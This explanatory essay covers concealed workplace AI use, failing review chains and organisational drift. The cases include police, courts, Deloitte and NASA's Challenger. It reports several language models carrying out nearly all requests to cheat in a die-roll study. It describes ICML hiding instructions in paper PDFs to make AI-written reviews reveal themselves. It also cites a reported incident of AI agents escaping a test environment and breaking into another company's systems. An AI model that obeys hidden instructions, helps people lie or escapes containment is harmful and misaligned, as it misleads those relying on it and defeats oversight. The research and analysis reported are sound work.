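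Freelancers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2 per cent, and they were less accurate, at 76.4 per cent against 79.1. They switched less even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them on expected accuracy alone. They had reason to worry about being seen to switch, because when returning freelancers later rated one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

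These freelancers couldn't hide their reliance on AI, so they used it less and did worse work. Office workers can often keep using it without telling anyone. Monitoring them may not be a simple remedy, because it could lead them to cut back and do worse work too.

### Rules, jobs and appearances

Unclear rules also give workers a reason to conceal their AI use. In the Melbourne survey, 56 per cent of employees who used AI had done so without knowing whether they were allowed to, and only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Workers who ask for permission may be refused, so they can keep using the tool by not asking.

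Bans may make concealment worse. Gillespie and colleagues found that 67 per cent of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI admitted to conduct such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. The figure was 56 per cent where a policy guided its use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. Misconduct may also have prompted some of the bans, since an employer who discovers customer data in a public chatbot has a good reason to ban it. Either way, a ban makes it riskier for workers to be honest, because anyone who mentions using the tool is admitting to misconduct.

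Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The safety of this workaround depends on what people put into the tools and what they do with the output.

Workers may also fear for their jobs. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that once a company has trained an AI system on the knowledge of a ten-person team, it might keep only three of them. Employees who explain exactly how a tool does their work could therefore give their employer a reason to dismiss them. They may fear extra work as well, since a clerk who admits that a summary now takes three minutes may find that the daily target goes up again.

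The evidence that these fears cause concealment is mostly anecdotal. In the Melbourne survey, two in five employees believed AI would replace jobs in their area, but fewer than one in five said it had reduced job security at their workplace. Forty per cent said AI had lowered their workload, while 26 per cent said it had raised it. Workers who conceal the time AI saves them are likely to be among the 40 per cent.

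Pressure to appear up to date leads some workers to exaggerate their knowledge of AI or its benefits rather than hide their use of it. Almost half of employees in the Melbourne survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and 28.3 per cent of workers in WalkMe's survey admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that some employees lie about how much AI has helped them. Such exaggeration can damage checking as much as secrecy does if it leads a manager to raise targets, as in the appeals office.

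### Does delegating to a machine make people less honest?

People may find it easier to cheat when a machine does it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-roll game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

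The first experiment had 597 participants. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

- When participants wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75 per cent were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the program on, about 50 per cent chose the honest examples.
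- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine instead of plainly ordering a lie, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".

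The 15 per cent figure is close to the roughly 14 per cent of participants who would look honest if everyone chose at random, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone unsure what the dial did might reasonably leave it near the middle. The researchers found the same pattern after relabelling the dial and when they analysed the reported rolls, but a middle setting inflates the reported rolls too. The experiment is good evidence that vague goals produce more false reports, but weaker evidence that 85 per cent of people wanted to cheat.

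Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and a language model. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask the model for noticeably more than the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Across this game and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent, even though refusing cost them money.

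Those models are old now, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. The game is also very different from office work. The most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents, nobody had colleagues or a reputation to consider, and participants lied about a number instead of skipping a check.

The effect of vague instructions is the part most likely to carry over to workplaces. A supervisor who tells an AI agent to "clear the backlog by Friday" can benefit from skipped comparisons without ordering anyone to skip them. A supervisor who gives a human clerk a target of forty summaries a day can benefit in the same way, though the clerk might object.

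### Catching people who broke an agreed ban

Surveys depend on workers admitting that they use AI, so some researchers have looked for traces of it in the work itself. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. In a later study, Veselovsky and others estimated that around 30 per cent did so when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and disabling copy and paste cut that by about half. These are historical estimates for one kind of task, but they show that some workers still use AI after being asked not to.

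A much larger test came in 2026 from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. ICML had two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

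*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then set a trap. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both was very unlikely to be a coincidence. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

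The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. People checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, but that share understates the problem. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI for some tasks. The hidden-text trap also mostly caught reviewers who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted in its answer, even though word of the trap had spread early in the review period.

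An anonymous survey after the conference found far more rule-breaking than the trap did. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that 22.5 per cent of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Those who broke the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and chairs responded, so the true rates could be quite different. The survey also counted any use of a model, while the trap was designed to catch pasted text.

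Software that detects AI writing is an unreliable measure of AI use, though its results suggest that use is wider still. Kim and colleagues report that one detector, Pangram, classed only 52.2 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 37 per cent under the permissive policy. They also cite work by Saha and colleagues showing that detectors often misclassify human reviews polished by a model as model-written, so the other 47.8 per cent of reviews under the ban did not necessarily break it.

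The conference's assurance that no reviewer had used AI was false for some papers. Kim and colleagues could compare results under the two policies because ICML had assigned some papers and reviewers to them at random. Under the ban, reviewers' scores averaged 3.31 and the conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers; under the permissive policy, the figures were 3.32 and 26.5 per cent. But reviewers broke the rules under both policies, which makes the comparison less reliable, and similar acceptance rates don't show that anyone read the papers carefully.

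NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid similar instructions in its papers later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text, assumed a paper's authors had planted it to fool AI reviewers, and at first rejected the paper. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues pasting in AI-written reviews.

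## How unchecked work passes through later approvals

The clerk's skimming would matter less if a later reviewer caught the errors the clerk missed. Many organisations count on this, and have a supervisor, a senior manager and sometimes an outside body approve the finished document. Two careful reviewers are far better than one, but later approvals add little if each reviewer reads only a few of the documents, and almost nothing if they all skip the same ones.

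### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer who reads every draft and catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 5. A second, equally good reviewer, whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, catches 90 per cent of those 5 and leaves 0.5 on average.

Now suppose both reviewers sign all 1,000 drafts but each reads only 20 per cent of them. Each catches 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the errors and misses 82 per cent. If they choose their drafts independently, 50 × 0.82 × 0.82, or about 34 errors, remain. If they both read the same 200 drafts, nobody reads the other 800, and all of the roughly 40 errors in those 800 remain.

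| How the reviewers work | Errors left, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One reads everything | 5 |
| Two read everything and miss errors independently | 0.5 |
| One reads 20% | 41 |
| Two each read 20%, chosen independently | 34 |
| Two read the same 20% | 40 |
| Two each read a different 20% | 32 |

A second reviewer who reads the same fifth as the first removes about one more error, although every draft now carries two signatures. Doing better than one person who reads everything would take twelve reviewers, each reading an independently chosen fifth. If all twelve read the same fifth, 40 errors would still get through.

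Reviewers who read every word can also fail together. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise 5 of the 50 errors, perhaps because they share a misunderstanding of the law, but both catch all the others. Each still has a catch rate of 90 per cent, yet together they leave 5 errors instead of 0.5. More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

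m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors (m = 0.1), both miss 1 per cent of errors when r is zero, 2.8 per cent when r is 0.2 and 10 per cent when r is 1. A manager who tested each reviewer separately would find a 90 per cent catch rate in all three cases.

### Why reviewers lean on one another

A worker who considers only their own time has good reason to trust a colleague's check. In the earlier example about when to check, a tool with a 5 per cent error rate lost the worker an expected 25 minutes per unchecked item, so a 10-minute check was worth doing. If the worker believes that a colleague catches 90 per cent of the errors, the expected loss falls to 2.5 minutes and the check is no longer worth doing. This holds whether the colleague checks before or after the worker. Two workers who each trust the other will both skip the check, and all 50 errors get through.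 Either would start checking again if they learned that the other had stopped, but they see only a signature, which doesn't show whether the other person checked.

A signature shows only that someone approved a document. The signer may have compared every line with the source, looked at two pages, or trusted the author without reading it.

Reviewers used to be able to judge a draft partly by its appearance, because hurried writers often left typos, gaps and half-finished sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drafts come from careful writers, and that 90 per cent of careful drafts look polished but only 20 per cent of careless ones do. Then 82 per cent of polished drafts come from careful writers. If an AI tool makes every draft look polished, that share falls to 50 per cent, and a reviewer who still relies on polish will trust careless work too much.

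Reviewers with the same targets and training tend to miss the same errors because they share habits, such as skipping the appendix, routine cases or a trusted author's work. A shared AI tool can have a similar effect. If a clerk uses a model to summarise a file, a supervisor asks the same model whether the summary is sound, and a manager asks it for a three-line version, one misreading may survive all three steps. If the supervisor gives the model only the summary, the check cannot reveal that the summary contradicts the file. Switching to a different model helps only if the new model makes different mistakes.

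### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham's city council barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group acted on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The police later gave it a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

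Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable at the time, traces the false match through the force in a letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026). Most of the rest of this account comes from *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) by Cooke, who was the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) by the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs.

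| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager researches Maccabi's last UK match with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and emails the result to the "silver" commander, who plans the operation |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager briefs the result to the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set strategy. The silver commander's plan also contains it |
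| 16 October | The advisory group decides to exclude the away fans. The police briefing that day does not mention the match |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the silver commander's written report, which includes the match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the error came from a Google search |
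| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs to say that it came from Copilot |

Anyone could have found that the match never happened by checking a list of fixtures. The force's football officer had also searched Google for Maccabi's last UK match, but the false answer stayed in the plan. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents never went through it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report, yet the most senior level of the force approved it.

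The people outside the force who might have caught its errors relied heavily on what it told them. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the force's account.

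The false match probably did little to bring about the ban, since the advisory group had made its decision eight days before receiving the written report. Cooke does think the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Most of the inaccuracies concerned disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. For instance, the written report put the number of Dutch police deployed at 5,000. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption".

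Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot, while the committee saw confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Either way, the approvals let through human errors as well as AI ones. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment of the fans. This is another way for reviewers' failures to become correlated, because officers who all expect a club's supporters to be dangerous are likely to let the same exaggerations pass.

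Outsiders exposed the problems. *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the report and published their objections in November 2025, and MPs then questioned Guildford about the match. He first defended the rest of the document, and the Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* quotes him as standing by its "key tenets". The Copilot search emerged during Cooke's inspection, when someone from the force told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

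The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but found that others in the force knew about the AI search by 6 January. It also criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not looking into the matter after MPs first asked. When Guildford gave evidence to Parliament as chief constable, he was in much the same position as any late approver, because he was repeating what subordinates had told him.

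Guildford retired on 16 January 2026, and his temporary replacement apologised for the force's failings (Morris, 2026). In August the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

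The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report recommends strong quality checks on any intelligence that AI helped to produce. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI. Staff bypassed the force's existing intelligence structure, so these checks would help only if staff could not bypass them too.

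### Two rulings from American courts

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in the case. Three days later Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case because it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In both cases, the defendants' lawyers had found the errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists them.

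In a letter answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, Wingate (2025) explains that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to draft the order. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check, but somebody placed this early draft on the docket, the court's public record, without any of that review. An intern had similarly used AI for Neals's decision, and FedScoop reports that both judges cited premature entry on the docket.

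By the judges' account, then, these rulings never reached the reviewers, rather than getting past them through inattention. Nobody reading the docket could have known this, because each ruling appeared under a judge's name, with the full force of a court order. Even the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, in its introduction to Grassley's speech, describes them as orders that the judges "approved". That may be loose wording, or the writer may have thought that a judge approves whatever goes out in the judge's name. The account of what happened inside chambers comes mainly from the judges, who had an obvious interest in how it looked.

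Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from the public docket. In an order of 1 August, he called the mistakes "clerical". Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) notes that he refused at the time to explain them. In his October letter, he wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in legal reasoning. He defended removing the original by saying he didn't want anyone to cite a flawed order. The removal made it harder for the public to see what had gone wrong, although a copy survived as an exhibit to a later motion.

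Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. A printout proves that a case exists but not that anyone read it, and it would not have helped anyone spot the four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The second clerk might well have noticed them. But Wingate's chambers already had several levels of review, and adding another does not by itself stop someone from posting the wrong file.

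Neals adopted a multilevel review policy and a written ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology. The ban may also be hard to enforce, since Neals said the intern's law school already prohibited AI use in internships.

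### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. It cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Looking up the references would have exposed both problems. Deloitte either didn't do this or didn't do it properly, and the department then accepted the report.

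Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. One reference credited a law professor at the same university with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Rudge went on to find about 20 errors and alerted the media.

The department said Deloitte had confirmed that "some footnotes and references were incorrect". In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The model very plausibly caused the false references, but this is an inference, because Deloitte did not publicly blame the model.

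The department also said that the substance of the review stood and that the recommendations had not changed. That could be true, since an analysis of software need not depend on a law professor's book. But while Rudge could check the references, few outsiders could check the analysis of the department's computer system. The careless references give readers some reason to worry about the rest of the review, but most readers can't check whether it is sound.

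### The errors that nobody exposed

These errors were all discovered because someone outside the organisation could check a fact or a citation, and most of those people also had a reason to look. The lawyers in Mississippi were defending a law that the judge had just paused, and the decision to exclude Maccabi's fans had caused an international row. An AI-written briefing about a match between two less controversial clubs might contain an equally false statement that nobody notices.

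One therefore cannot tell from exposed cases how common unexposed ones are. The four documents described here could be a tenth of 40 faulty documents or a thousandth of 4,000. Official records don't give the total either. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only "anecdotally" of judges acting over suspected AI use in court filings, and did not systematically track such cases nationally.

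Exposed cases are also unrepresentative of the errors that AI tools make, because omissions are harder to spot than false citations. In the appeals office, a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter contains no false statement for anyone to look up. Suppose that 100 faulty documents contain a false citation and 900 leave out an important fact. If outsiders expose 20 per cent of the false citations but only 0.1 per cent of the omissions, they will find 20 false citations and about one omission. Newspaper readers would conclude that AI tools mainly invent references, although nine in ten of the faulty documents left out a fact instead.

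News reports also leave out the times when approvals work. When a supervisor catches an invented legal case before a ruling goes out, there is usually no scandal and often no record. The police, court and Deloitte cases show that several layers of approval can fail, but not how often they fail or whether AI has made them fail more often. If more failures are exposed next year, the reason might be more errors or just more people looking for them.

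To estimate how often unchecked work is approved, someone has to check approved documents that nobody has complained about. The ICML conference organisers came closer to this than most, because they put hidden instructions in every paper instead of waiting for authors to object to a review. They could still miss more careful reviewers who broke the rules.

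## How repeated shortcuts become normal practice

When nobody exposes a skipped check, the people who skipped it learn only that nothing went wrong. They have a little less reason to do the check next time, and after enough months without an incident, new staff may not know that anyone ever did it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this kind of process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book explains how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

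The engineers measured the fault, wrote reports about it and, together with their managers, formally accepted it before one flight after another. Unlike the clerk's quiet skimming in the appeals office, this case shows that a standard can slip even when people write everything down.

### How NASA came to accept the damage

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

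| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying, without reporting the damage to the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal if the primary failed | Reclassified the seal as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
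| February 1984 | Gas eroded two more primary rings | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and accepted it on future flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas blew past primary rings and heated a secondary one | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a "launch constraint" in July and waived it for every later flight |

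The 0.090-inch limit, the supposed maximum erosion of a ring, shows how erosion came to be accepted. Thiokol had tested a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion and it still held, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. Then engineers found a ring with erosion of nearly twice the limit. NASA said that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak test at higher pressure would in future catch any that didn't.

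The stronger test was a serious engineering answer, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, through which hot gas could reach them. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about the link between test pressure and damage.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. In outline:

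1. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger.
2. They officially recorded the problem.
3. They analysed the evidence.
4. They and their managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

The successful flight then became a precedent. Engineers compared new damage with the damage they had accepted before, although the original design had allowed for none. The appeals office would do something similar if its managers formally accepted two serious errors in every 100 summaries, then three the next year because two had caused no complaints, then four.

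The danger looks more obvious now than it did then. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances that would not recur. Thiokol noted, for instance, that the January 1985 launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage became frequent, it began to look normal for the boosters.

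Senior reviewers were poorly placed to correct this. Vaughan found that thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody intends to hide it.

### Did NASA's managers gamble?

After the Challenger disaster, many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to stay on schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot gives little reason to think the next is safe.

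Vaughan began with much the same view. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and picked three apparent rule violations to study in depth. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. For example, a waiver of a launch constraint at NASA was a document signed after an extra review, but the Commission had taken "waiving" to mean ignoring the constraint. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had produced the earlier charts that justified flying.

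She concluded that the managers had made a mistake, rather than deliberately risking lives to keep to the schedule. Schedule and cost still mattered a great deal, because they influenced what both engineers and managers considered a reasonable compromise. The difference between a mistake and a deliberate risk affects the remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows that a launch is dangerous but can't deter one who believes it is safe.

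Vaughan's account is persuasive about the years of approvals but slightly oversimplifies the last few months. NASA's rules required managers to report a launch constraint to the next level up, and apparently nobody did. Five days before the launch, staff wrongly marked the O-ring problem as closed in the tracking system, so it did not come up as an open constraint at *Challenger*'s review. Thiokol had asked for the closure while still working on a repair. Its engineer Brian Russell told the Commission that he made the request "because I was asked to do it."

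Not everyone inside the shuttle programme saw the risk as routine. In a July 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" and wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan argues that colleagues would have read "catastrophe" as an official category that covered over 700 shuttle parts, but his stated fear is hard to read that way.

The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is the best evidence that the problem went beyond a few reckless managers. After *Challenger*, NASA had transferred or retired the managers responsible and rewritten many procedures. Yet over the years it grew used to another fault, insulating foam that broke off and struck the shuttle during launch. The official investigators found much the same organisational causes as Vaughan had, but the two accounts are not independent because she worked on their staff.

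### How little 24 safe flights proved

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which reassured many people at NASA. Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in a loss, and that flights are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the usual upper bound on the loss rate:

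p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A loss rate above about 12 per cent would have been unlikely to produce 24 safe flights in a row. But the record didn't rule out a rate of 10 per cent, which would produce the same result about 8 per cent of the time.

The shuttle's first 24 flights, all safe, could not settle a disagreement within NASA about its risk. Feynman reports in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if management was right. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have become only 56 per cent sure of management's. To show from safe flights alone that the rate was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 300 of them,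 and about 300,000 to show that it was below 1 in 100,000. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in 68.

Even the 12 per cent bound was too generous to NASA, because the flights were not alike. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F (about −1°C) at launch, and no earlier flight had launched with joints below 53°F. In bench tests at Thiokol in 1985, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the joint opened, but one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

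The flight records also contained a warning about cold. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at anything from 53 to 75°F. Among all 24 flights, 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all 4 of those at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after the fact, but the bench tests gave a separate reason to suspect the cold.

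### Pressure and practical drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered a more general explanation of why organisations move towards danger. He described work as taking place within three limits. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third.

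Within these limits, people have some freedom in how they do a job, so they try small variations. They keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push the work away from the limits on workload and cost, and often towards the limit on safety. In the appeals office, the two pressures are the tedium of comparing files and the target of forty summaries a day.

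People would back away from the safety limit if they could see it, but extra layers of protection can hide it. When someone skips one of several checks, the others usually prevent any visible harm. The risk of an accident then depends on what colleagues elsewhere have also stopped doing. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to separate decisions about the ship, its cargo, its timetable and its crew. The people who made them were each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently and could not see how the decisions combined. In such cases, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour eventually sets off the accident. Rasmussen argues that if that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have set it off later.

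Safety campaigns counter the pressure to take shortcuts, but only while managers keep them up. Rasmussen thinks it is more promising to show people where the safe limit is and let them practise working near it.

Scott Snook, an American army officer, studied how practice comes apart from written rules. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* explains that the pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters while under the control of an American radar plane. Almost two years of investigation found no single culprit. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. It happens in stages:

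1. Planners write rules for a whole operation, on the assumption that its units will depend closely on one another.
2. Day to day, the units mostly work apart, and some of the rules seem pointless.
3. Each unit develops habits that suit its own work, and newcomers learn the habits as the job.
4. An unusual event brings the units together, and each expects the others to follow the written rules.

In Iraq, the helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies, so the crews could not simply talk to each other. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) also points to overlapping responsibilities and unclear protocols between the units. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, treat the same accident as a loss of control over safety at every level of the organisation. They focus more on the commanders who should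 have noticed that practice had changed.

NASA changed its official standard and signed off on each change. The appeals office is closer to practical drift, in which the written rules stay the same but people stop following them. The supplier of the AI tool may assume that a clerk compares every draft with the file, because the contract requires it, while the clerk may assume that the supplier tests every new version on cases like the office's own. If neither check is happening, they don't find out until an update starts producing bad summaries.

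### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are now at work in the leading AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened outside oversight. Their evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

AI companies are under pressure to move quickly. They compete for customers and prestige, and governments in the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who urge caution must now prove their case against those who want speed, as they had to at NASA. They rely largely on general arguments, including a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book. A model can show why a company might cut back on safety work, but showing that a company did so requires records of its release decisions.

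Companies may also be falsely reassured. They treat good results on standard tests as evidence that a model is safe, and an uneventful release may then make it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence of danger an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that earlier successes had led the company to relax its standards. Evidence of that, comparable to the O-ring records, would be a written safety limit, a result that exceeded it, and a decision to raise the limit because previous models had caused no trouble.

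The main evidence for structural secrecy is that several safety researchers have resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products ahead of safety. Their accounts deserve attention, particularly where people who left separately describe the same events. But researchers who are satisfied with how a company handles safety have little reason to say so publicly. The resignations also don't establish whether leaders properly understood the researchers' concerns. If they didn't, that would be structural secrecy. If they did and released the product anyway, it would look more like the deliberate calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for NASA's decisions.

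Weak oversight is the easiest of the four to confirm, because companies publish many of their safety policies. They largely write these policies themselves, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the way American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But they also call AI regulation "embryonic", which suggests that outside oversight has been weak from the start. Oversight that was always weak may be just as dangerous as oversight that has eroded, but it makes drift harder to establish because there is no earlier, stricter standard to compare with.

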